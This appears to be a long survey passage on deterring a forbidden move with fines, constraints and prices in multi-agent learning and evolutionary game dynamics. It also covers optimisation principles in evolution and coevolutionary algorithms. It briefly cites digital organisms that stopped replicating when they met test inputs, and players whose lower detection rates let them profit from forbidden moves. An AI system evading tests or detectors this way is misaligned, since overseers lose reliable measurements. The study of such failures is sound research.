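Shaping therefore can't get rid of F in the four-move game. Suppose matches have no end, γ is 0.9, and the potential is 0 until a player first uses F and −10 from then on. The shaping term is −9 in the round when the player first uses F, and 0.9 × (−10) + 10, or +1, in every later round. Discounted back to the round of the first F, the later points are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9 and cancels the penalty.

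Shaping can still affect which equilibrium learners reach, because it changes what they try first. That could help in the game with the harmful move R′, which has many equilibria, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. To remove a bad equilibrium, the designer has to change what the players gain by deviating, and the size of that change matters.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine of half a point left every player using F. The exact threshold is easiest to find if the fine, c points for each use of F, goes to the opponent, which keeps the game zero-sum. F then scores 1 − c against rock, paper and scissors and draws with itself.

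If c is below 1, F still beats every other move, though by a smaller margin, so the earlier argument still holds and the only equilibrium is for both players to always use F. If c is above 1, F loses to every other move. An equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors then does better than F against any opponent, so no equilibrium includes F. If c is exactly 1, F draws with every move, and an equilibrium can include it with any probability.

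The threshold is the same if the fine goes to nobody. Ann no longer collects c when Bob plays F, but she has no influence over that income, so losing it doesn't change her choices. If c is below 1, the fine makes both players worse off without changing their behaviour. Both still play F and each ends up with −c, whereas fines paid to each other would cancel.

If the designer detects F only with probability p, the expected fine is pc, so c must exceed 1/p. With one use in ten detected, the fine must exceed 10 points. It must be higher still if the detector also flags innocent moves with probability q, because playing F then raises the expected fine by only (p − q)c, and c must exceed 1/(p − q). With p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the threshold is 20 points, and at that level innocent players lose an average of one point per round.

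The detection probability p also depends on the player. A fine of 20 deters a player whom the detector catches 10 per cent of the time, because the expected fine is 2. A variant caught only 4 per cent of the time faces an expected fine of 0.8 and still profits from F. The designer therefore has to set the fine for the lowest detection rate that any variant can reach, which perhaps nobody knows in advance.

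### Fines under evolutionary selection

These thresholds assume that players respond to their average scores. Many evolutionary algorithms instead hold small tournaments and copy the winner, which can move the threshold. Suppose detection is certain, the fine is 1.5 points, and nobody receives it. When F meets rock, F scores −0.5 and rock scores −1. An algorithm that copies the higher scorer of each match copies F, even though F is not part of any equilibrium. To prevent this, the fine would have to exceed 2 points. Giving the fine to the opponent doesn't affect the equilibrium, but it raises rock's score to +0.5 and returns the threshold to 1 point.

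Unreliable detection is worse still. If the designer catches F one time in ten and the algorithm selects after a single round, a player of F beats an honest rival nine times in ten. A larger fine doesn't change this, because the most a fine can do to a candidate is stop it from being copied.

Practitioners often avoid tuning a penalty. The simplest alternative is to delete every candidate that breaks a constraint. Kalyanmoy Deb's widely used rules, from 2000, rank every candidate that satisfies the constraints above every candidate that doesn't. They rank the first group by score and the second by the size of the violation. In the same year, Thomas Runarsson and Xin Yao proposed a looser method that sometimes compares candidates by score alone, even if they break a constraint, because a search may have to pass through candidates that break constraints to reach a good one that satisfies them.

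With Deb's rules, a single detection puts a candidate below all the honest ones. If the designer detects F one time in ten, a candidate that always plays F has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 44 rounds undetected. But the rules rank only violations that the designer has measured, so Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped replicating when they met the test inputs, would have counted as fully compliant.

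### A weight that is provably large enough

In the four-move game, the threshold follows from a few lines of algebra. *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2022) computes one for a class of Markov games. Each agent has an individual reward and an ethical reward, which is negative for violations and positive for praiseworthy acts. The designer multiplies the ethical reward by a weight w and adds it to the individual reward. The aim is to find a w at which every Nash equilibrium of the combined game consists of ethical policies that are also as good as possible for the individual.

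Their example has two agents crossing a grid, with rubbish in the way of one of them. An agent earns 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The ethical reward is −10 for pushing the rubbish onto the other agent and +10 for putting it in a bin. For the agent on the left, the ethical policy has a discounted individual value of −0.59 and an ethical value of 2.4. The next most ethical policy, which harms nobody but ignores the bin, has values of 0.59 and 0. If w is the weight on the ethical value, the two policies are equal when −0.59 + 2.4w = 0.59, so w is about 0.49. The agent on the right has a shorter path and loses more by the detour, so its policies are equal at a higher weight, 0.7. The designer takes the larger weight and adds a little, which gives 0.71. Both agents then learned to use the bin, which reduced each agent's individual reward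 by 6 per cent.

One of the guarantee's two main premises is that each agent has a dominant ethical policy. Whatever the other agents do, this policy must be ethically best and, among ethical policies, best for the agent. Rock-paper-scissors has no such policy because the best permitted move depends on the opponent's, and many competitive games will fall outside the theorem for the same reason. The premise isn't necessary, though, since a fine above 1 still works in rock-paper-scissors. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that testing whether a Markov game has dominant equilibria is an open problem.

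The second premise is that agents are hardest to persuade when all the others already behave well. This fits cases such as rescuing a drowning child, where one rescuer is enough. In a contest, the opposite may hold. Suppose losing to F meant losing 3 points instead of 1, perhaps because the loser has to rebuild a crashed program. F would still gain only 1 against honest rivals, so a penalty of 1.5 would deter it there. Against a rival who uses F, however, an honest player would score −3 and another user of F would score −1.5. Universal F would therefore remain an equilibrium alongside the honest one, and a weight calculated with honest rivals would be too low to rule it out.

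### Constraints and prices

A designer can also leave the reward as it is and limit a second quantity. The standard model is a constrained Markov decision process, which Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, write as

maximise V(r) subject to V(u) ≥ 0.

V(r) is the expected total reward, and V(u) is the expected total of a separate score u. To permit F in at most 1 per cent of rounds, the designer can set u to 0.01 in rounds without F and −0.99 in rounds with F.

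The usual way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective as a weighted term. This gives the Lagrangian, V(r) + λV(u), where the weight λ ≥ 0 is called the Lagrange multiplier. The agent chooses its policy to maximise this sum, while the algorithm chooses λ to minimise it, so λ rises when the agent breaks the constraint. *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (2022) treats this as a zero-sum Markov game between the policy and the multiplier.

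Suppose Bob always plays the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, and Ann uses F in a fraction f of rounds. Her average score is f, so her best score within the limit is 0.01. The Lagrangian per round is f + λ(0.01 − f). Its maximum is 1 − 0.99λ when λ is below 1, where Ann does best to use F always, and 0.01λ when λ is above 1, where she does best never to use it. The lowest of these maxima is 0.01, at λ = 1, which equals her best score within the limit. The difference between these two values is called the duality gap, and strong duality holds when it is zero, as it is here.

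The right multiplier here equals the penalty threshold. At that value the Lagrangian is 0.01 whatever f is, so Ann has no reason to keep F to 1 per cent. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier as it runs can push her back and forth between always using F and never using it, with only the average near the limit. The last policy alone may break the constraint badly, so *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves its guarantee for an equal-weight mixture of all the policies that the algorithm produced.

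For one agent in a known environment, the duality gap is zero. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap can appear when the agent must prepare for the worst of several possible environments. Competition creates a similar problem, because a rival can choose which environment the agent faces.

### Two players with one budget

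Limits on conduct often apply to players jointly, as with a cap on total pollution. Suppose Ann and Bob may use F at a combined rate of at most 1 per cent. If Ann uses the full 1 per cent and Bob uses none, neither can gain by a permitted change. Bob would like to use F too, but any use would break the limit. Every other split of the full 1 per cent is stable in the same way.

Ann's average score in these equilibria ranges from −0.01 to +0.01, so this zero-sum game has no single value. Strategies from different equilibria also don't combine safely. If each player follows the equilibrium that favours them, they use F at twice the permitted rate. A single value and strategies that combine safely made the minimax theorem useful, but both require that each player's options not depend on what the other does.

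Penalties also become less reliable. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves strong duality for agents that share one objective, provided that some joint policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare (Slater's condition). But *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) shows that strong duality can fail in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing strategy. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for a broader class of games, but describes it as too strong for its setting. The condition requires that, whatever policies the others choose, each player has a reply that satisfies the constraints with room to spare. This condition fails in the game with a shared budget, since Bob can use up the whole allowance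 and leave Ann no slack.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless prove a guarantee for two competing learners. The players don't know the rules that govern how their states change. After each episode, the algorithm adds the latest overshoot of the joint budget to the price, or lowers the price if they stayed within it, but never below zero. Either player can cause an overshoot, so the designer must decide who pays, and Ding and colleagues charge both. With high probability, the total violation over T episodes is at most of the order of

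(|X| + |Y|) L √(T(|A| + |B|)),

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states of the two players, |A| and |B| their numbers of actions, and L the length of an episode. The same bound applies to their regret, a measure of how far play falls short of a constrained equilibrium.

The bound grows with the square root of T, the number of episodes. If everything else came to 1, it would allow 100 units of violation over 10,000 episodes and 1,000 over a million. The average per episode goes to zero, but the total may keep growing. In practice the other factors are much larger than 1. With ten states and four actions for each player and ten steps per episode, they come to about 566, even without the hidden constants and logarithms. The bound would then allow nearly 57,000 units over 10,000 episodes, or 5.7 per episode, when no episode can contain more than 20. Lowering the bound to an average of 0.1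 per episode would take about 32 million episodes.

The violation in this theorem is also a net figure, so episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls this soft violation and contrasts it with hard violation, which counts only the excesses. Soft violation can be zero while hard violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For example, if the budget is one F per match and a player alternates between none and two, the soft violation is zero, but the player exceeds the budget in 5,000 of 10,000 matches.

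Ding and colleagues' theorem also requires that each player's moves affect only that player's own state. A game of tag can meet this condition if the players don't block each other. Go doesn't meet it, because both sides play on one board, and neither does a contest in which F crashes the opponent's program. The theorem further requires that some joint policy stay strictly within the budget. The constrained quantities are never negative, so the budget can't be zero, and the theorem can't cover a complete ban on F.

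The third premise is that the constraints vary at random around a fixed average and no adversary controls them. Ding and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues that makes some premise of this kind necessary. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) describes it as an impossibility theorem for two-player games. A learner cannot keep both its regret and its total violation growing more slowly than time if regret means the shortfall from the best fixed action that meets the constraint over the whole period. Later researchers got positive results by comparing the learner only with actions that meet the constraint in every round. A 2022 result allows violation of the order of T^(3/4) over T rounds, or about 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds if the constant is 1. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial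 Losses* (2026) gives the same rate for a single agent whose losses an adversary chooses.

In competition, an adversary may well control how hard a constraint is to obey. A rival that benefits when an agent breaks a rule would seek out situations where the rule is hardest for that agent to follow.

### Recent work on constrained games

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 avoids this difficulty by studying agents that cooperate. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives a team one reward and one cost budget per episode. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), agents share a limited resource, and no agent's actions are assumed to affect another's state. The guarantees are modest even for teams. Ying and colleagues note that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known or expected, and they prove convergence only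 to a first-order stationary point. Small changes to the policy at such a point bring no first-order improvement, but a very different policy might be much better. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) has the same limitation.

Among games where players have separate interests, the best results are for potential games. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove that agents can approach a constrained equilibrium without a central coordinator, under some technical conditions. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) proves that equilibria exist in a wider class of games with shared constraints, but its proof that the learning method works also covers only potential games. It leaves zero-sum games and Markov games to future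 work. Rock-paper-scissors is not a potential game, because its best replies form a cycle and no single function can increase at every step of a cycle.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) gives the first proof that two independent learners can converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games where payoffs depend on how often the learners visit each state and take each action, not just on a sum of rewards. A designer could use such a payoff to penalise each use of F more heavily as F becomes more common. The penalty would still have to be large enough to deter F, because the learners would converge to an equilibrium of whatever payoff the designer wrote.

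*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) comes closest to a constrained version of the minimax guarantee. It covers a finite zero-sum game in which one player knows the full state and the other sees only part of it. The algorithm limits both players to strategies that satisfy the constraints at every stage, not just on average, and returns a pair of strategies within ε of equilibrium. However, it needs a complete description of the game, including every move available to either player.

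## Does natural selection under competition maximise a fitness function?

A population reaches the optimum or equilibrium of a game only if selection takes it there. Competition usually breaks the conditions of the biologist Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem, which seems to support the common view that selection makes each generation fitter until fitness reaches a maximum. If that view were right, a designer could study the maximum and ignore the route to it.

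### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Fisher's theorem follows from the Price equation, a more general result that describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives both, then presents a model of AI evolution in which fitness doesn't depend on rivals.

Suppose type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and has reproductive fitness wᵢ, and let w̄ be the mean fitness. After selection, type i's share is xᵢwᵢ/w̄. Now take any trait, such as leg length in wolves. Let zᵢ be its value in type i, zᵢ′ its average value among the offspring of type i, and z̄ its average in the population. The next generation's average is the sum of zᵢ′xᵢwᵢ/w̄ over all types. Subtracting z̄ and rearranging gives the Price equation:

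change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + Σ (xᵢwᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if fitter types tend to have more of the trait. The second term is the effect of mutation, or of anything else that makes offspring differ on average from their parents.

Fisher's theorem is the case in which the trait is fitness itself and there is no mutation. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

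change in w̄ = Var(w)/w̄.

Variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it keeps rising until all the remaining types are equally fit. For example, suppose half the wolves in a population leave one cub each and the other half leave three. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean should rise by ½. Three quarters of the cubs belong to the fitter type, and the new mean is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5.

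Mutation can cancel this rise. If a third of the better type's cubs revert to the poorer type, the mean stays at 2. Mutation can also make a lower peak more successful than a higher one. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population spread around a fitness peak. Under this formula, with two traits and a suitable mutation rate, a population around a peak of height 3 grows by a factor of only 1.5 per generation, while one around a peak of height 2.4 that is 1.7 times as wide grows by a factor of 1.6. The population on the wider peak grows faster because more of its mutants are still fit. Experiments on viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

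### When fitness depends on who else is present

The theorem also requires each type's fitness to stay the same as the population changes, but in a contest it rarely does. In the game with the forbidden move F, suppose each player leaves two offspring plus its average score, and half the population plays rock and half plays F. The F players average +½ and leave 2.5 offspring each, while the rock players average −½ and leave 1.5. The variance in offspring number is ¼ and the mean is 2, so Fisher's formula gives a rise of ⅛ in mean fitness.

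F's share grows from ½ to ⅝, but everyone now meets F more often, which lowers both types' payoffs by ⅛ of a point. F players leave 2.375 offspring, rock players leave 1.375, and the mean is again exactly 2.

The same thing happens in every symmetric zero-sum game, because the population's scores add up to zero however its members play. Mean fitness can't rise or fall, so the designer would learn nothing about behaviour from a theorem that it never falls. The Price equation still holds and correctly gives the rise in F's share from ½ to ⅝. But it covers only one generation at a time, because the covariance changes as the population does.

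In other games, selection can lower mean fitness. A half-point fine on playing F, paid to nobody, is too small to stop F from spreading. When a fraction f of the population plays F, the mean score is −f/2, so it falls from 0 to −½ as F takes over.

### Circling for ever

Without F, the game is plain rock-paper-scissors, and selection doesn't settle at all. The standard model is the replicator dynamics, in which each type's share grows at a rate equal to its average score minus the population's mean score. Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock scores s − p on average, paper r − s and scissors p − r, and the mean is zero, so

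dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r).

The growth rate of the product r × p × s is the sum of the three shares' growth rates, (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r), which is zero, so the product never changes. It is 1/27 at the Nash equilibrium, where the three shares are equal, and smaller everywhere else, so a population that starts away from the equilibrium never reaches it. If half the population starts with rock and a quarter with each of the other moves, the product is 1/32, and each move's share swings between 50 per cent and about 19 per cent for ever.

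Over a full circuit, rock's share returns to its starting value, so s and p must have the same average. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so each move's share averages one third. A designer who looked only at long-run averages would see the Nash equilibrium, although the population never plays it.

The circle also depends on players reproducing continuously. If they instead reproduce in separate generations, and again leave two offspring plus their average score, the three shares are multiplied by factors that average 1. Three positive numbers that average 1 have a product below 1 unless they are all equal, so r × p × s shrinks every generation. The population spirals outwards until one move is nearly extinct. In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually eliminates a move, and if that move is scissors, paper then eliminates rock.

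### What an optimisation principle requires

Natural selection maximises a fitness function in some populations even though their members affect one another. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996; journal version 2008) gives the exact condition for this.

Fitness, written ρ(X, E), is the long-run growth rate of a small group of type X in environment E. The environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including the other members of its species. An established type X creates its own environment, E(X), in which it neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, so ρ(X, E(X)) = 0. A rare mutant Y can invade if ρ(Y, E(X)) is positive. Evolution stops at a type that no available mutant can invade.

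An optimisation principle is a function ψ(X) that evolution maximises under any constraint on the available types. The words "under any constraint" are essential because anyone who already knew where evolution would stop could otherwise choose a function with its maximum there, and that function would be uninformative (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011, *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*).

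Metz and colleagues prove that an optimisation principle exists if and only if the trait "acts one-dimensionally". This means that each type has a single score ψ(X) which, in any given environment that residents can create, settles whether the type grows or shrinks, and that a higher score is always better. In symbols,

sign ρ(X, E) = sign α(ψ(X), E),

where α increases with ψ.

One direction of the proof is short. An established type has a growth rate of zero, so any mutant with a higher score must grow and any mutant with a lower score must shrink. Each successful invasion therefore raises the score. For the other direction, consider a constraint that allows only two types, X and Y. A principle that works under every constraint must predict the winner of this contest too, so

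sign ρ(Y, E(X)) = sign (ψ(Y) − ψ(X)).

The single number −ψ(X) now summarises everything that matters about the environment E(X). Metz and colleagues call this number φ(E) and interpret it as the quality of the environment. Since φ is the negative of the residents' score, evolution lowers φ whenever it raises the score. Every optimisation principle therefore comes with a pessimisation principle, by which evolution makes the environment as bad as the residents can survive. Gyllenberg and colleagues write that in the end "the worst attainable world remains", along with the types that can just cope with it.

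For example, suppose birds compete for 100 nest sites, and only birds with a site breed. Half of all adults and young survive the winter. In spring the sites go to survivors at random, and the rest leave. If each breeding bird raises three young, there are 400 birds in autumn and 200 in spring, or two for each site. A mutant that raises five young has more offspring competing for sites, so its descendants take over. Once every breeding bird raises five, there are 300 birds in spring, or three for each site. Evolution has maximised the number of young, but still only 100 birds breed each year, and each bird's chance of a site has fallen from a half to a third.

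Even when evolution maximises something, the quantity can depend on how crowding affects births and deaths. Metz and colleagues consider an animal that bears more young per year the longer it takes to mature. With annual death rates of 0.25 for the young and 0.45 for adults in uncrowded conditions, their formulas put the best age of maturity at 5 years if crowding reduces births, about 3.5 if it adds equally to both death rates, and about 3 if it kills only the young. Predicting which age will evolve therefore requires knowing how crowding affects the animal.

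### Two strains of a disease

Epidemiologists long assumed that diseases evolve to maximise R₀, the number of hosts that a single case infects in a population otherwise free of the disease. Metz and colleagues use a simple model to show when this fails, and Gyllenberg and colleagues extend it. Let S be the density of healthy hosts and I the density of infected ones. An infected host infects others at the rate βS and never recovers. It dies at the ordinary rate d plus an extra rate α due to the disease, so it lives for 1/(α + d) on average. One case of a new strain therefore causes

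R = βS/(α + d)

new cases. The strain spreads if R is above 1, and an established strain has R = 1.

Suppose crowding lowers the hosts' birth rate but doesn't affect d. An established strain then leaves a density of healthy hosts equal to (α + d)/β, and a mutant spreads if its own value of (α + d)/β is lower. Evolution therefore maximises β/(α + d), which in this case ranks strains in the same order as R₀, and so minimises the density of the healthy hosts that the disease needs to spread.

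The result changes if crowding by all hosts, healthy or infected, raises the death rate to d₀ + κ(S + I), where κ is a constant. A new strain's success then depends on both S and S + I, and no single number can describe the quality of the environment. The table compares a mild strain (α = 1, β = 2) with a severe one (α = 8, β = 4). Births exceed ordinary deaths by 10 per host in an empty environment, and d₀ = κ = 1.

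| Effect of crowding | Healthy hosts left by mild strain | Healthy hosts left by severe strain | R of a severe case where mild is established | R of a mild case where severe is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hosts lower the birth rate | 1 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| Healthy hosts raise the death rate | 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| All hosts raise the death rate | 4 | 3.44 | 1.07 | 1.02 |

With the first two effects, the mild strain always wins and leaves fewer healthy hosts. With the third, each strain can invade the other, so both persist. An optimisation principle would have to give each strain a higher score than the other, which is impossible.

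This happens because the severe strain grows faster than the mild one only when the density of healthy hosts is above 3.5. With the first two effects, neither strain leaves a density that high. With the third, the mild strain leaves a density of 4, which favours the severe strain, and the severe strain leaves 3.44, which favours the mild one.

The second effect shows a different mistake, which is to pick the wrong quantity. Evolution maximises (β − κ)/(α + d₀) there, not R₀. The mild strain wins even though its R₀ is only 1.7 and the severe strain's is 2.1.

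Optimisation models have succeeded in biology despite these results. Gyllenberg and colleagues' explanation is that a type no mutant can invade is, by definition, the best available in the environment it has created. A biologist who measures that environment can often predict the trait by maximising fitness in it. The method doesn't predict what will evolve after the environment changes, for example under a new fishing regime.

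Selection can even drive a viable population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. The early models resembled the tragedy of the commons, in which behaviour that benefits each individual ruins the group, and they had no optimisation principle. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) showed that evolutionary suicide can also happen when selection does maximise something. This could happen under the pessimisation principle, for example, if each winner leaves fewer resources than the last until they fall below a threshold from which the population can't recover.

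### Cycles and hills in the same game

*Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle in evolution* (Gyllenberg and Service, 2012) provides a test that requires only a record of which types can invade which. Under mild technical conditions, an optimisation principle exists unless the record contains a pair of types that each keep the other out, or a cycle, such as one in which Y can invade X, Z can invade Y and X can invade Z. Two types that can each invade the other also form a cycle, and some ties also rule out an optimisation principle.

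A single cycle is therefore enough to rule out an optimisation principle. Rock-paper-scissors contains a cycle, so it has no such principle. The four-move game has none either, even though F beats every other move and takes over whenever it is present. An optimisation principle would have to work under every constraint, including a ban on F, and banning F leaves a cycle.

While F is allowed, its share does rise steadily. This makes the share a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always rises as a system changes. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann note in lecture slides that a Lyapunov function belongs to one model, whereas an optimisation principle has to cover all possible constraints on the traits. A designer who wants to predict the effect of banning something needs an optimisation principle, which is the stronger property.

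It isn't easy to tell in advance which populations have an optimisation principle. Gyllenberg and colleagues list many kinds of life cycle that guarantee one, but they don't give a complete classification. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) still described the biological meaning of the mathematical conditions as unclear.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the score of a match is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses average to zero over all opponents.

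The four-move game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Against the four moves in equal proportions, F averages ¾ and every other move averages −¼. With these averages as ratings, F is rated 1 above every other move, which is what it scores against each of them. Subtracting the rating differences from the payoffs leaves plain rock-paper-scissors, with F drawing against everything. Selection raises the population's average rating until everyone plays F, and if the designer removes F, only the cycle is left.

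The ratings depend on how much weight each opponent gets. In plain rock-paper-scissors with equal weights, every move has a rating of zero. If rock has twice the weight of either other move, the ratings are ¼ for paper, 0 for rock and −¼ for scissors. A designer who tested agents against this pool would conclude that paper was the strongest move.

Self-play relies on the transitive part, where an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. In the cyclic part, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore train a growing population, adding agents that do well against the population's current Nash equilibrium. This greatly outperformed self-play in two games about dividing limited resources. They also prove that if one population can reproduce all of another's strategies by mixing its own, it does at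 least as well as the other. This gives a population an objective to improve even when no single agent can be best.

### Prices that create a hill

Designers can change the payoffs. Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, showed how to add prices so that selection moves towards an outcome the designer wants. Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extended the method beyond road traffic.

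Let xᵢ be the share of a large population that chooses action i, and uᵢ the payoff of that action, which may depend on all the shares. The total payoff is U = Σ xᵢuᵢ. The designer sets the price of action i at

Pᵢ = −Σⱼ xⱼ ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ,

which is the loss that one more user of action i would currently impose on everyone else. After paying, a user of action i receives uᵢ − Pᵢ. By the product rule for derivatives, this is exactly ∂U/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the total would rise if more people chose i. The game then has U as its potential, meaning that a change that benefits the player who makes it also raises U. If better-paid actions tend to grow faster, U rises for as long as the population keeps changing. If U is also concave, it has no separate lower peaks where the population could get stuck, so the population reaches the maximum from any starting point.

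For example, suppose commuters choose between a narrow road and a wide one. If a fraction v of them choose the narrow road, the trip takes 60v minutes on the narrow road and 40 + 20(1 − v) minutes on the wide one. Without tolls, drivers switch until the times are equal, which happens when three quarters take the narrow road and everyone travels for 45 minutes. The average time would be shortest, at 40 minutes, if half the drivers took each road, with trips of 30 minutes on the narrow road and 50 on the wide one.

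Sandholm's toll for a road is the number of drivers on it multiplied by the delay that each extra driver adds. When three quarters of the drivers use the narrow road, its toll is worth 45 minutes of a driver's time, and the wide road's toll is worth 5. Travel time and toll together then come to 90 minutes on the narrow road and 50 on the wide road, so drivers switch. At an even split the tolls are worth 30 and 10 minutes, both totals are 60, and nobody wants to change. The designer can return the money in equal shares without affecting anyone's choice. The designer also doesn't need to know the best split beforehand, because the tolls depend only on current traffic.

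The guarantee covers many ways people might adjust their behaviour, but it requires several conditions. The designer must observe how many people choose each action and know how those numbers affect payoffs. People may have private preferences that the designer doesn't need to know, but these must add a fixed amount to the payoff of an action. The list of actions must be fixed, and each person's effect on the total must be negligible. If the total isn't concave, the population could settle on a poor equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, every action must also be present at the start, because these dynamics never introduce a missing one. Sandholm notes that without a potential, evolutionary dynamics can cycle for ever or even become chaotic.

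*From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) studies tolls when drivers value their time differently. The harm done by one more driver then depends on who is on the road as well as how many, so a designer who sees only total traffic can't calculate the right toll. Even if the designer knows exactly who is on each road, tolls based on the current harm can leave the population at a poor equilibrium, because the total payoff is no longer concave. Fujishima instead calculates tolls from total traffic as if each road had the mix of drivers it would have at the best outcome. With two groups of drivers on a simple network, this makes the best outcome stable from any mixed starting point under the replicator dynamics.

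In a symmetric zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other players' losses, so Sandholm's formula sets the price of each action equal to its average score. Every player then receives zero after the price is deducted. The total payoff is constant, so selection favours no action over another. A designer can include harm to outsiders in the total, as Sandholm allows, for example by subtracting h for each use of F. Users of F then receive −h and everyone else receives zero, so F dies out for any h above zero. But the pricing also removes every reward for playing well, which was presumably the reason for using competition.

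A fine above the 1-point threshold, paid to the opponent, eliminates F but keeps the competition. With a fine of 1.5 points under the replicator dynamics, the fraction f of the population that plays F changes at the rate

df/dt = −½f(1 − f),

so it shrinks towards zero from any mixed starting point. Rock, paper and scissors go on circling. This population never settles and has no optimisation principle, but the designer still has a guarantee about F. The proof requires only that F do worse than average against every mixture of the other moves.

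## Do coevolutionary algorithms find an equilibrium and keep it?

The replicator dynamics describe a very large population that chooses among a few listed moves. A coevolutionary algorithm usually searches a space far too big to list. A strategy of 100 yes-or-no decisions has about 10³⁰ versions, and the algorithm may hold only a few thousand of them at a time. It has to discover good strategies by mutation, which can also destroy them. Since 2022, computer scientists have proved, for a few simple games, how long some of these algorithms take to reach an equilibrium and how long they stay there.

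### How scores against rivals can mislead

*Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) traces three common failures of coevolution to scores that depend on the current rivals. If the rivals are all far stronger or far weaker than the candidates, every candidate gets the same score and selection cannot favour the better ones, a problem called loss of gradient. If the game is intransitive, the population can cycle. And if a skill helps only against one kind of rival, the population may lose it when that kind dies out.

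*A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Benford and Lehre, 2024) notes that even tiny games can contain cycles. In one such game, two players start with six counters and take turns removing one or two, and the player who finds none left loses. A strategy is a string of six digits, where the first is the number to take when one counter is left, the second when two are left, and so on. Whoever starts, 111121 beats 122112, which beats 121222, which beats 111121.

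Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, measured how much scores can differ from true quality. They evolved rules for updating a row of nine cells, each 0 or 1. A good rule made every cell take the value that most cells had at the start. There are only 512 possible starting rows, so they could test each rule on all of them and compare the result with its score on the 64 rows that were evolving alongside it. In some generations the correlation was negative, so rules with higher scores tended to be worse. Over ten runs, coevolution still found better rules than exhaustive testing did with the same number of tests, particularly early on. The best of the four scoring methods gave a row extra credit for distinguishing between rules that few other rows could distinguish.

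### What counts as progress

Yo and de Jong could make this comparison because they had decided what a good rule was. Any coevolutionary method needs a similar decision about which strategies, or mixtures of strategies, count as solutions. This is called a solution concept. They list three common ones: the highest average score against all opponents, the Nash equilibrium, and the Pareto-optimal set. The last treats each opponent as a separate objective and includes a strategy if any other strategy that does better against one opponent does worse against another.

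These three standards can conflict, as they do in the game with R′, the harmful copy of rock. Paper has the highest average score against the four moves because it beats two of them. At a Nash equilibrium, paper and scissors each have probability 1/3, and rock and R′ share the remaining 1/3. The Pareto-optimal set contains all four moves. A population that shifts from such an equilibrium towards pure paper therefore raises its average score against the four moves but gets further from equilibrium.

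Once the designer has chosen a solution concept, an archive that stores past strategies outside the population can prevent backsliding. The Nash Memory, for example, keeps a mixture that no stored strategy beats. If it holds rock and then receives paper, it switches to paper, and if scissors then arrives, it switches to an equal mixture of all three. It still has rock available even if rock has died out in the population. Yo and de Jong name one archive for each of the three solution concepts, and each archive has a theorem that its approximation to the solution never gets worse.

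The theorems assume that sufficiently diverse candidates keep arriving. If the variation operator never produces scissors, the Nash Memory will keep playing paper forever, even though scissors always beats it. The theorems also put no limit on how long improvement takes, and Yo and de Jong warn that a good approximation may take infeasibly long. In the four-move game, such an archive would improve until F arrived and then play only F.

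### Why some methods are better on average

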